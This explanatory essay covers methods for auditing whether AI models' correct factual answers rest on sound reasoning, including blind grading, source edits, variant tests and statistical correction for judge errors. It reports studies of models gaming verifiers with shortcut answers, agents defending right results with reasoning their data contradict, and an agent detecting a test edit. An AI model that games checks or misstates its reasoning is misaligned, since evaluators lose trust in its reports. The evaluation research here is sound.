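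In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the wording, format, context or language of questions about 4,411 facts and mathematics problems. One model correctly placed Acolman Municipality in Mexico, but placed it in Pakistan when the context changed. The researchers also measured how much each model's internal representation of a question shifted between versions. When Qwen2.5-7B had answered the original question correctly, it got 83.8% of the new versions right where its representation was stable and 66.3% where it was not. However, some of these changes are large. A model that fails in another language may know that language less well, so the failure doesn't show that its English answer was lucky.

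The share of answers that fail also depends on the number of rewordings. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports how many answers fail under one rewording and how many fail under at least one of five. If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, 10% of right answers would fail under one rewording and 41% would fail under at least one of five.

### Asking about similar things

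Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, found many cases like Kestrel Bridge in Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and things that share a name. They gave models documents about several people called Michael Jordan, for example, and asked where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged facts about different people.

Knowing the separate facts doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone.

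Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, combine the main question and its neighbours in a single score. If a model answers the main question correctly with frequency *f*, and *m* related questions with frequencies *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, the score is

*f* × (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

Suppose a model always gets the main question right, gets three related questions right 90% of the time, and gets a fourth right 10% of the time. The plain average for the related questions is 70%, but this score is 52%. The extra weight on a single bad result is useful because one question about Eastrick can reveal more than ten rewordings can.

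The researchers took questions that models had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on questions with high scores and by 23 to 29 points on questions with low scores. In a pilot study of 995 such questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. This is good evidence that consistently correct answers aren't necessarily robust, but weaker evidence that they were lucky, because people can also be talked out of things they know.

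### Changing or removing the source

The auditor alters a source by replacing the answer in the supporting passage with a plausible alternative. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) does this, then mixes the edited passage with four related ones that don't contain the answer. That study counts declining to answer as the right response. In the bridge example, the right response is the replacement year, because the auditor told the model to rely on the pages. The auditor has to decide which response counts as right before running the test.

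Editing a page tests whether the answer came from that page, not whether the answer would change if the fact were different. If a model reliably remembers 1931 and still gives that date when the council's page is edited to say 1934, it is still right about the bridge. But if it cited the council's page for 1931 before the edit, the result suggests that the citation doesn't show where the answer came from.

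Edits can also go wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used automatic rules to corrupt the passages given to one small model. The rule for changing numbers altered all three passages in only 6% of the cases where it was supposed to, mostly because the passages contained no suitable number. An auditor who didn't check the passages would have credited the model with resisting edits that never happened. Even when Fasolino ran the same prompt twice, the two replies matched word for word only 88.4% of the time.

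Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show why an unedited comparison is necessary. They repeated a test by Wallat and colleagues that plants a few words from an answer in another passage to see whether the citation moves there. In one version, the researchers planted the words in passages that a small model was already citing for something else. The model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and every time without them, so the high rate is not evidence that the words moved the citations. In a version without this problem, the planted words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

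A model that depends on the decisive source should decline to answer when that source is removed. When *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) removed every document, accuracy fell almost to zero and most models replied "Unanswerable". But a refusal doesn't prove that the model's original answer came from the source. Fasolino's model declined all 147 times when it had only irrelevant passages, although it got 83.7% of the answers right when told to use its own knowledge. In such a model, a relevant page might only trigger an answer the model already remembers.

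The result also depends on the text that remains after a passage is removed. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models declined to answer 95% of the time when the remaining passages were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when three of the search methods supplied passages on related topics. An auditor who removes the council's page should therefore leave the Penholt page in place.

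The auditor can change the question so that it has no answer, for example by asking when Kestrel Bridge opened in a town that has no such bridge. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) does this by changing one figure or premise in a solvable problem. It recommends letting the model say when a problem is flawed, but warns that an answer format that encourages this can also make the model worse at solving the sound version. Auditors therefore need to test the model on both the flawed and the sound versions.

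### Right results that fail under new conditions

*Position* (Eulig, 2026) tested scientific explanations this way. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the light reaching a simulated detector. In 4 of 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with reasoning that its own data contradicted. Eulig calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". It also happened in 3 of 8 attempts with two Gemini models. The conference abstract gives 4 of 8, but the full paper counts one of these as an ordinary failure because the claimed result didn't hold up either.

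Three of the Claude agents measured how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres from the detector, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. At 25 metres, both shares were 51%. The higher electron share at 10 metres actually came from the length of the events. Electron events there produced about eight times as much detected light, including a few late arrivals that stretched the event, so its first quarter lasted longer and included more of the light. Within a fixed window of one nanosecond, the burst was stronger for muons, with 37% of their light arriving in that time compared with 17% for electrons.

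Eulig proposes turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about a condition that the agent didn't use to support it, then checking the prediction against data. This exposed four of the seven cases. The three described above required a different check, which works only if someone already knows the right measurement. Eulig was the only person to classify the attempts and designed both checks afterwards, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. A wrong explanation can also predict correctly in every condition tested, so passing the first check doesn't confirm the explanation.

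### Testing the same answer on an equivalent problem

A model may answer an auditor's new question with a different method from the one behind its original answer. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing the original answer on an equivalent problem. The models received descriptions of trains and had to write a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. An ordinary check accepts both the rule and the list, because both give the right direction for every train in the problem. The researchers then renamed the trains and cars and applied the same answers. The lists failed because they relied on the old names, while the rules still worked.

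The table shows the results for the 250 hardest problems. The middle column adds the shortcuts to the answers that survived renaming.

| Model | Passed the ordinary check | Still passed after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 68% | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77% | 3% |

The weakest of the three models looks best on the ordinary check. In a separate experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for passing the ordinary check and the other for passing the renamed version, and only the first learned the shortcut.

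This technique works only when the answer contains a method, such as a rule about red cars that can be applied to new trains. An auditor of factual answers usually has to ask a new question, because an answer like "1931" can't be applied to another bridge. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) does this by rewriting probability problems with the same logic but a different story, so that models can't easily recall the solution.

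### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%. The share of responses with correct reasoning fell almost as much, from 57.9% to 45.9%.

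Each model answered every version five times. Akimitsu's consistency score is 1 if all five answers are the same, and drops by 0.2 each time the answer changes. The score averaged 0.88 without the passage and 0.87 with it, so the models repeated themselves almost as reliably when half of their answers were wrong. The test used a setting that minimises random variation, so repetition was likely, but the result still shows that consistency alone is not evidence of sound reasoning.

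With the passage, the five models that had no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, by about 0.02, while their accuracy fell by 14 points. Akimitsu concludes that they settled on wrong answers, though the effect is small and rests on few models. Stability can mislead in another way. The passage hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, but that accuracy was only about average.

An AI that answers correctly, but fails when someone adds an irrelevant passage, wasn't necessarily lucky the first time. A misleading paragraph can confuse even a student who can solve the problem, so the 13-point drop is not an estimate of how many answers were lucky.

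### Which questions count as related?

A true belief about mathematics can be lucky even though it could not have been false, as with Pritchard's coin toss. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses a similar case, in which Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces random numbers, and it happens to show 156. Entering 12 × 13 again would expose this calculator, but exposing one that is stuck on 156 requires a different calculation.

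Philosophers disagree about which related questions count. Pritchard includes every belief formed on the same basis, while Williamson includes beliefs in similar propositions formed on similar bases. Zhao describes a counterexample from Sven Bernecker, in which Mia asks a customer in a football bar how a match ended and learns that it was a tie. The bar's customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, even though she could easily have been told a false score. A defender of safety can reply that the score is a separate question, or that her basis was the specific statement that the match was a tie.

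The same dispute affects the bridge table. A model that reads dates accurately but often misreads measurements may get the bridge's length wrong even though its answer about the year was not lucky. Grundmann (2020), in *Saving safety from counterexamples*, warns that counting too many beliefs leads to scepticism. By that standard, a person looking at a real cup would not know it was a cup if someone might easily have left a fake spoon on the same table.

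A method can also pass on every related question and still be lucky on the one that matters. In another of Zhao's cases, Roger relies on Novak, a friend at MI6 who is truthful about everything except whether the agency keeps human brains in vats. Novak wrongly believes that it does and lies to hide this, so he tells Roger that it doesn't, and Roger believes something true. An auditor who asked Novak about other subjects would find nothing wrong. The auditor could also ask what Novak himself believes about the vats, and he would lie. But Zhao argues that counting such questions would deny knowledge to people in other cases who clearly have it.

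In the blog post *Epistemic luck*, Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that checking similar situations is the wrong way to identify luck. Schwarz imagines a nineteenth-century astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict, correctly, that two asteroids won't collide. The laws give the wrong paths, and the real reason the asteroids miss each other involves general relativity. The prediction would be true in all similar situations, but it is still lucky because the evidence supports it only under a false assumption. The Penholt answer likewise depends on the false assumption that the page describes the Aldermoor bridge. Without that assumption, the page doesn't support 1931, however many variants the model gets right. A trace may not state the assumption, but the question about Eastrick can help a grader find it.

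## How would an audit of factual answers work, step by step?

The procedure proposed below combines blind grading, support checks and variant tests. Researchers have tried most of its parts on AI, but none of the studies above has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What the auditor does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Draws questions at random and collects the model's answers | Tried on AI |
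| Record | Saves the trace and every page the model opened | Borrowed from forensic case notes |
| Grade | Has someone assess the reasons without the reference answer | Blind grading tried on AI; masked years and criteria written in advance borrowed from forensic science |
| Vary | Reruns the model with changed questions and pages | Tried on AI |
| Check | Compares the answer with the reference | Standard for AI benchmarks |
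| Classify | Places the answer in the four-case table, with an extra column for "I don't know" | Counting lucky successes tried on AI; extra column adapted from forensic science |

### Collecting the answers

The auditor samples questions before anyone knows which answers are right, because a sample of complaints would contain few answers that were right by luck. *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of questions about audio from Southeast Asia, includes such an audit. Its developers sampled a tenth of the items in every task and examined 543 answers from each of three models. Among the correct answers, the stated reasoning had no basis in the recording, or contradicted it, in 8.7% of cases for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 15.0% for GPT-Audio 1.5 and 26.1% for MERaLiON-3-10B. The developers call these lucky guesses, but add that the labels describe only the stated reasoning, not what caused the answer.

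For each answer, the auditor saves the trace, the searches, and the pages with their titles and dates, since a web page may change before anyone grades it. The record for the bridge answer contains the Penholt page, the trace that cites it, and the answer 1931. If the developer withholds the raw trace, a grader can still assess the pages but can't check the steps.

### Grading the reasons

The grader works in the order set out earlier, with the years masked. The page the model used describes the bridge in Penholt, which doesn't meet the grader's written criteria, so the answer fails on its inputs.

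*PANINI-DR* (2026) describes a blind check on research agents, AI systems that search for many sources and combine them. One model splits each answer into claims, and another compares the claims with the retrieved text without seeing the reference answer or the benchmark's verdict. The researchers then rebuild each answer from the supported claims alone and score it again, so an unsupported claim gets no credit even if it is true.

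A support grade should not depend on whether the answer is right, and *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) offers a way to test this. The experiment gave models prompts with a missing value and filled in that value in two ways, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. Of 64 answers, 21 lacked support, and 11 of those were right. The model had seen the same information in both versions, so a grader who passes the 11 right answers and fails the 10 wrong ones is grading correctness rather than support.

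Before relying on a judge model, the auditor should also test it on planted errors. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) reports such a test for a published score that counts a mathematical solution only if its answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. The researchers changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, and 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. One wrong number in a long solution may do little harm, but a judge whose verdict never changes in response isn't checking the steps. For factual answers, the auditor could replace a page about the right bridge with one that gives the same year for a different bridge.

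### Running the variants

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, explain why reading the record isn't enough. For any trace and answer, one can imagine two models that produce exactly that text but would respond differently if the evidence changed. A grader who sees a single run can't tell which model wrote it.

In one study, AI agents answered 18 questions about biological data, using versions of the data with the evidence intact, removed or reversed. The agents built on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data at all. They did all three of the following only 41% of the time: answer correctly, react when the evidence was missing, and follow it when it was reversed. The benchmark gave full marks to one run in which an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was absent from the data and still answered PECAM1,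 calling it "the only option left".

The 41% is not the share of answers with sound reasoning, because someone who knows the biology well may be right to keep an answer that doctored data contradict. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names so that the agents couldn't use what they remembered about the genes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. An auditor who accepts reliable memory as a sound reason should therefore decide before grading how reliable it has to be, for example right 95% of the time on similar questions.

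The auditor must also remove signs of the edits. One of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a change because of a file name left inside a compressed file. A web page could reveal the original year in its address, a caption or a footnote.

The model that gave the Penholt answer gets only 3 of the 8 variants right, and its errors confirm that it didn't check the town. A model could also pass the support check and fail this test, for example by citing the council's page but ignoring an edit to it.

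### Placing each answer in the table

Someone who hasn't seen the support grades then compares the answers with the references. The bridge did open in 1931, so the Penholt answer is a lucky success. References can be wrong. Ren and colleagues found defects in about 3% of the problems their experts examined, and Zhang and Li dropped 4 of 22 questions because the data didn't support their official answers.

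Like a forensic examiner's "inconclusive", an answer of "I don't know" can be graded against the evidence. It is sound unless one of the pages the model found met the grader's written criteria. The following results are invented to show what an audit of 200 answers might produce.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 90 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| Unsound reasoning | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
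| Total | 120 | 50 | 30 | 200 |

Accuracy is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 120) = 0.077,

so the share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 83%. This margin covers only the luck of which questions the auditor drew and assumes that the graders made no mistakes.

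The table also lets the auditor check the grading. Sound reasoning should make an answer likely to be true, and here 90 of the 100 answers with sound reasoning are right, compared with 30 of the 70 without. If the two rates were equal, the criteria might be faulty, or the model might have been answering from memory. *PageRecall* (2026) reports similar rates for the two groups in a system that answers questions from scientific literature. Among its multiple-choice answers, 22 of the 25 that the cited page supported were correct, as were 15 of the 16 that it didn't support. These samples are small, and the same model wrote and audited the answers.

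### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader who misses some unsound reasoning and wrongly flags some sound reasoning will report the wrong rate. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = detection rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a judge model graded the 120 correct answers and flagged 30 (25%) for unsound reasoning. Experts check another 150 correct answers from the same model, chosen at random, and find 30 with unsound reasoning. The judge flags 24 of those 30 (80%) and 12 of the 120 with sound reasoning (10%). The corrected rate of unsound reasoning is (25 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 21%, so about 79% of the correct answers had sound reasoning, rather than the 75% implied by the judge's flags alone.

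Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because researchers measured the test's false-alarm rate on only 32 people without HIV.

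The same thing happens in the bridge audit. Once the auditor allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, the 21% estimate has a margin of about 13 points. The 150 expert grades alone would give 20% with a margin of 6 points, so the auditor would do better to ignore the judge. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the margin would only fall to about 7 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, found the same problem in real data. On a benchmark of people's preferences between AI responses, none of the seven judge models was accurate enough to make the corrected scores more precise than the human labels used to correct them, though one model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

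Error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used judge models to compare Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, one judge's results put Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). That judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. An auditor who compares models therefore needs expert grades for each one.

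### Does the panel of Ren and colleagues overcount shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues say all their reported shortcut rates are lower bounds, because their panel of judge models missed real shortcuts more often than it flagged clean solutions. The panel caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had confirmed (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%).

The correction formula seems to contradict them. The panel flagged 22% of GPT-5.5's solutions, but with those error rates, the true share of shortcuts would be (22 − 16.8) / (61.2 − 16.8), or about 12%. Among 1,000 solutions with 120 shortcuts, the panel would catch 73 and wrongly flag 148 of the other 880, a total of 221. Misses outnumbered false alarms in the expert sample only because shortcuts made up 35% of it. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is about 30%, and below that the panel would overcount.

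The error rates vary, but this argument requires them to be the same everywhere. If the panel flagged 17% of clean solutions everywhere, it couldn't flag much less than 17% of any large set. It flagged only 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate on those must have been about 2% or less. On the hard problems, it flagged 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions, for which the formula gives an impossible −10%. It flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's, for which the formula gives 98%. Edwards and colleagues explain that impossible values can arise when error rates measured on one group don't hold for another.

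Ren and colleagues also chose the expert sample in a way that raises both the apparent detection rate and the apparent false-alarm rate. They selected 107 solutions that an earlier judge, a single model, had flagged and 193 that it had not, so flagged solutions were overrepresented.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a medical example of this effect in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 people who have a scan for cancer, 100 have an abnormal result, and 75 of those have a biopsy. Of the 400 with a normal result, only 40 have a biopsy. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan appears to catch 91% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 42% of people without cancer. Weighting the results to represent all 500 people changes these figures to 57% and 9%.

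Ren and colleagues publish enough data to make the same adjustment for the earlier judge. Experts confirmed 67 of its 107 flags and found 40 shortcuts among the 193 solutions it had passed. If it flagged 22% of all solutions, the two methods would give very different results.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with error rates taken directly from the sample | (22 − 20.7) / (62.6 − 20.7) | 3% |
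| Flagged and unflagged solutions weighted by how common they are | 22% × 67/107 + 78% × 40/193 | 30% |

The weighted estimate is the right one, because the experts saw too many flagged solutions but judged a fair sample of each group. When Ren and colleagues made this adjustment for the three strongest models in their original set, the estimated share of shortcuts rose from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. (The error rates they print for chemistry as a whole give about 33%.)

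The 12% for GPT-5.5 is therefore probably too low. The claim that the rates are lower bounds is plausible for the three models whose solutions the experts read, but remains unproven for the other eight. The adjustment also applies to the earlier judge, not to the panel behind the published rates. Adjusting the share of correct answers reached by shortcuts, which ranges from 8.2% to 44.1%, would require error rates measured on correct answers alone.

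An auditor can avoid this problem by having experts check a random sample of all answers. If the experts check extra flagged answers to save time, the auditor has to weight the flagged and unflagged groups, and the experts still need to check plenty of unflagged answers. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 normal scans would raise the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%.

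### One number or several?

In the invented audit, 45% of answers were both correct and soundly reasoned. A model could get that score with 90% accuracy and sound reasoning behind half of its correct answers, or with 45% accuracy and sound reasoning behind all of them. In the first case the model needs better reasoning, while in the second it may need better sources or may be too cautious.

Some researchers have nevertheless proposed combined scores. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, describe one for mathematics, called RAFS, that needs no reference answer. It combines four measures, each between 0 and 1:

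- *P*: how likely each step is to follow from the problem and the steps before it.
- *S*: how well the trace supports the answer, including whether the answer changes as expected when someone edits a key step.
- *C*: how consistently the model gives the same answer in 16 further attempts.
- *D*: how similar the reasoning is across the attempts that reach the most common answer.

With equal weights, the score is

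100 × (*P* × *S* × *C* × *D*)^(1/4).

Combining the four measures with a geometric mean lets one low measure reduce the score more than it would with an ordinary average. If three measures are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.1, the score is 52 out of 100, while an ordinary average would give 70.

Shukla and colleagues haven't published any results yet, and they limit the score to mathematics. They also warn that repeated attempts can share a misconception. The score would work badly on the bridge question. The Penholt trace reads well, supports 1931, and would probably come out much the same every time. Values of 0.95, 0.9, 1 and 0.9 would give it a score of 94. For factual answers, the score would need a check of the pages.

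*PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark about social behaviour in videos, takes the reference answer into account. A correct answer earns more credit if the evidence supports it and the logic holds, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This suits a ranking of models, but it gives a well-reasoned answer that turns out wrong the same score as a wrong guess.

*DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find the cause of a fault in a data system. It reports separately whether the agent named the right cause, how much of the relevant evidence it found, and what share of the expected reasoning steps it carried out and justified. It also flags correct answers with too little support as lucky guesses. An auditor of factual answers should likewise publish the full table, and could add a summary giving accuracy, the share of correct answers reached for sound reasons, and the rate of "I don't know" answers,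 each with a margin of error.

If accuracy is the only published figure, developers will have little reason to act on the others. In *PageRecall*, withdrawing every multiple-choice answer that the cited page didn't support would have cut accuracy from 90% to 54%, because the benchmark scored a blank the same as a wrong answer.

The share of answers that are fully supported also depends on how many claims the model makes. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares systems that let AI agents look up past information. Sources supported roughly nine in ten claims for every system. But a system that averaged 2.4 claims per answer had every claim supported in 82% of its answers, while one that averaged 4.9 had every claim supported in only 62%. This is another reason to score separately the claim that answers the question.

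### What to do with unlucky failures

Ten of the 50 wrong answers in the audit had sound reasoning. They must count against the model's accuracy, because a user who reads "1930" has the wrong year even if the model had good reason to trust the newspaper. But they shouldn't count against its reasoning. Training the model to avoid such answers might teach it to distrust good newspapers. Adding a source of later local news to the search tool would be a better remedy.

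If a wrong answer reached by sound reasoning earned half a point, nobody could tell from the total whether the model had been right more often or had reasoned better.

Graders can also too easily use the label to excuse a model. Before applying it, they should ask whether a reasonable search would have found better evidence, as reviewers of missed diagnoses do. If the council's page was the second search result and the model never opened it, the model's answer of 1930 was not due to bad luck.

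Unsupported answers need a different remedy. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, a program requested the missing evidence whenever it detected an unsupported claim, without being told which answers were wrong. All 10 wrong answers became right, and the 11 that had been right by luck stayed right and gained support. These were artificial cases in which the evidence was always available, so a search for an obscure bridge would succeed less often.

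### What would it cost?

If two graders each spend 15 minutes on an answer, 200 answers take 100 hours. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many answers, which take 400 hours. Ren and colleagues recruited 21 experts to label 300 solutions, but only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. An auditor with a small budget could have one person grade every answer and a second person grade a random quarter of them, then report how often the two agreed.

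Judge models cost less than experts, but measuring their errors still requires paying experts. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 expert labels keep the interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that case is zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If the corrected rate were one third, the same number of labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

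Shukla and colleagues expect RAFS, an automatic score, to use 12 to 25 times as much text as answering the question alone. They also calculate that if each of three edited steps had a 55% chance of passing their quality checks, RAFS would be unable to give a score 43% of the time because too few edits would pass. They intend the full version for expert review and for auditing datasets.

A full audit therefore makes sense for a sample of answers, or for a few answers with serious consequences. Someone checking a single answer quickly can open the cited page and look for the town's name.

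### What doesn't carry over from the professions

The auditor should rely on the saved pages and the variants rather than ask the model later why it answered 1931. The model would write a new explanation, possibly without any record of the original run. Questioning is more useful when a lawyer asks a fingerprint examiner under oath why they declared a match, or a supervisor asks a trainee doctor what an unclear note meant. People don't always know or admit their real reasons, but they can usually say which documents they read and can be caught in a contradiction.

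A laboratory can also suspend an examiner who ignores its procedure, and a medical board can withdraw a doctor's licence. Neither penalty would deter a model, so people have to be responsible for acting on an audit. The developer can change the model or its search tool, and an organisation that uses the model can stop using it for questions on which it reasons badly. An audit report should identify who is responsible for each action.

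In one way, a model is easier to retest than a person. A fingerprint examiner may remember a pair of prints and repeat the earlier conclusion, but an auditor can run a model in new sessions, where it has no memory of earlier ones, as many times as the budget allows. The developer has to keep the audited version available for these repeat tests. If an update replaces it before the auditor asks about Eastrick, the new version's reply is poor evidence of how the old one arrived at 1931.
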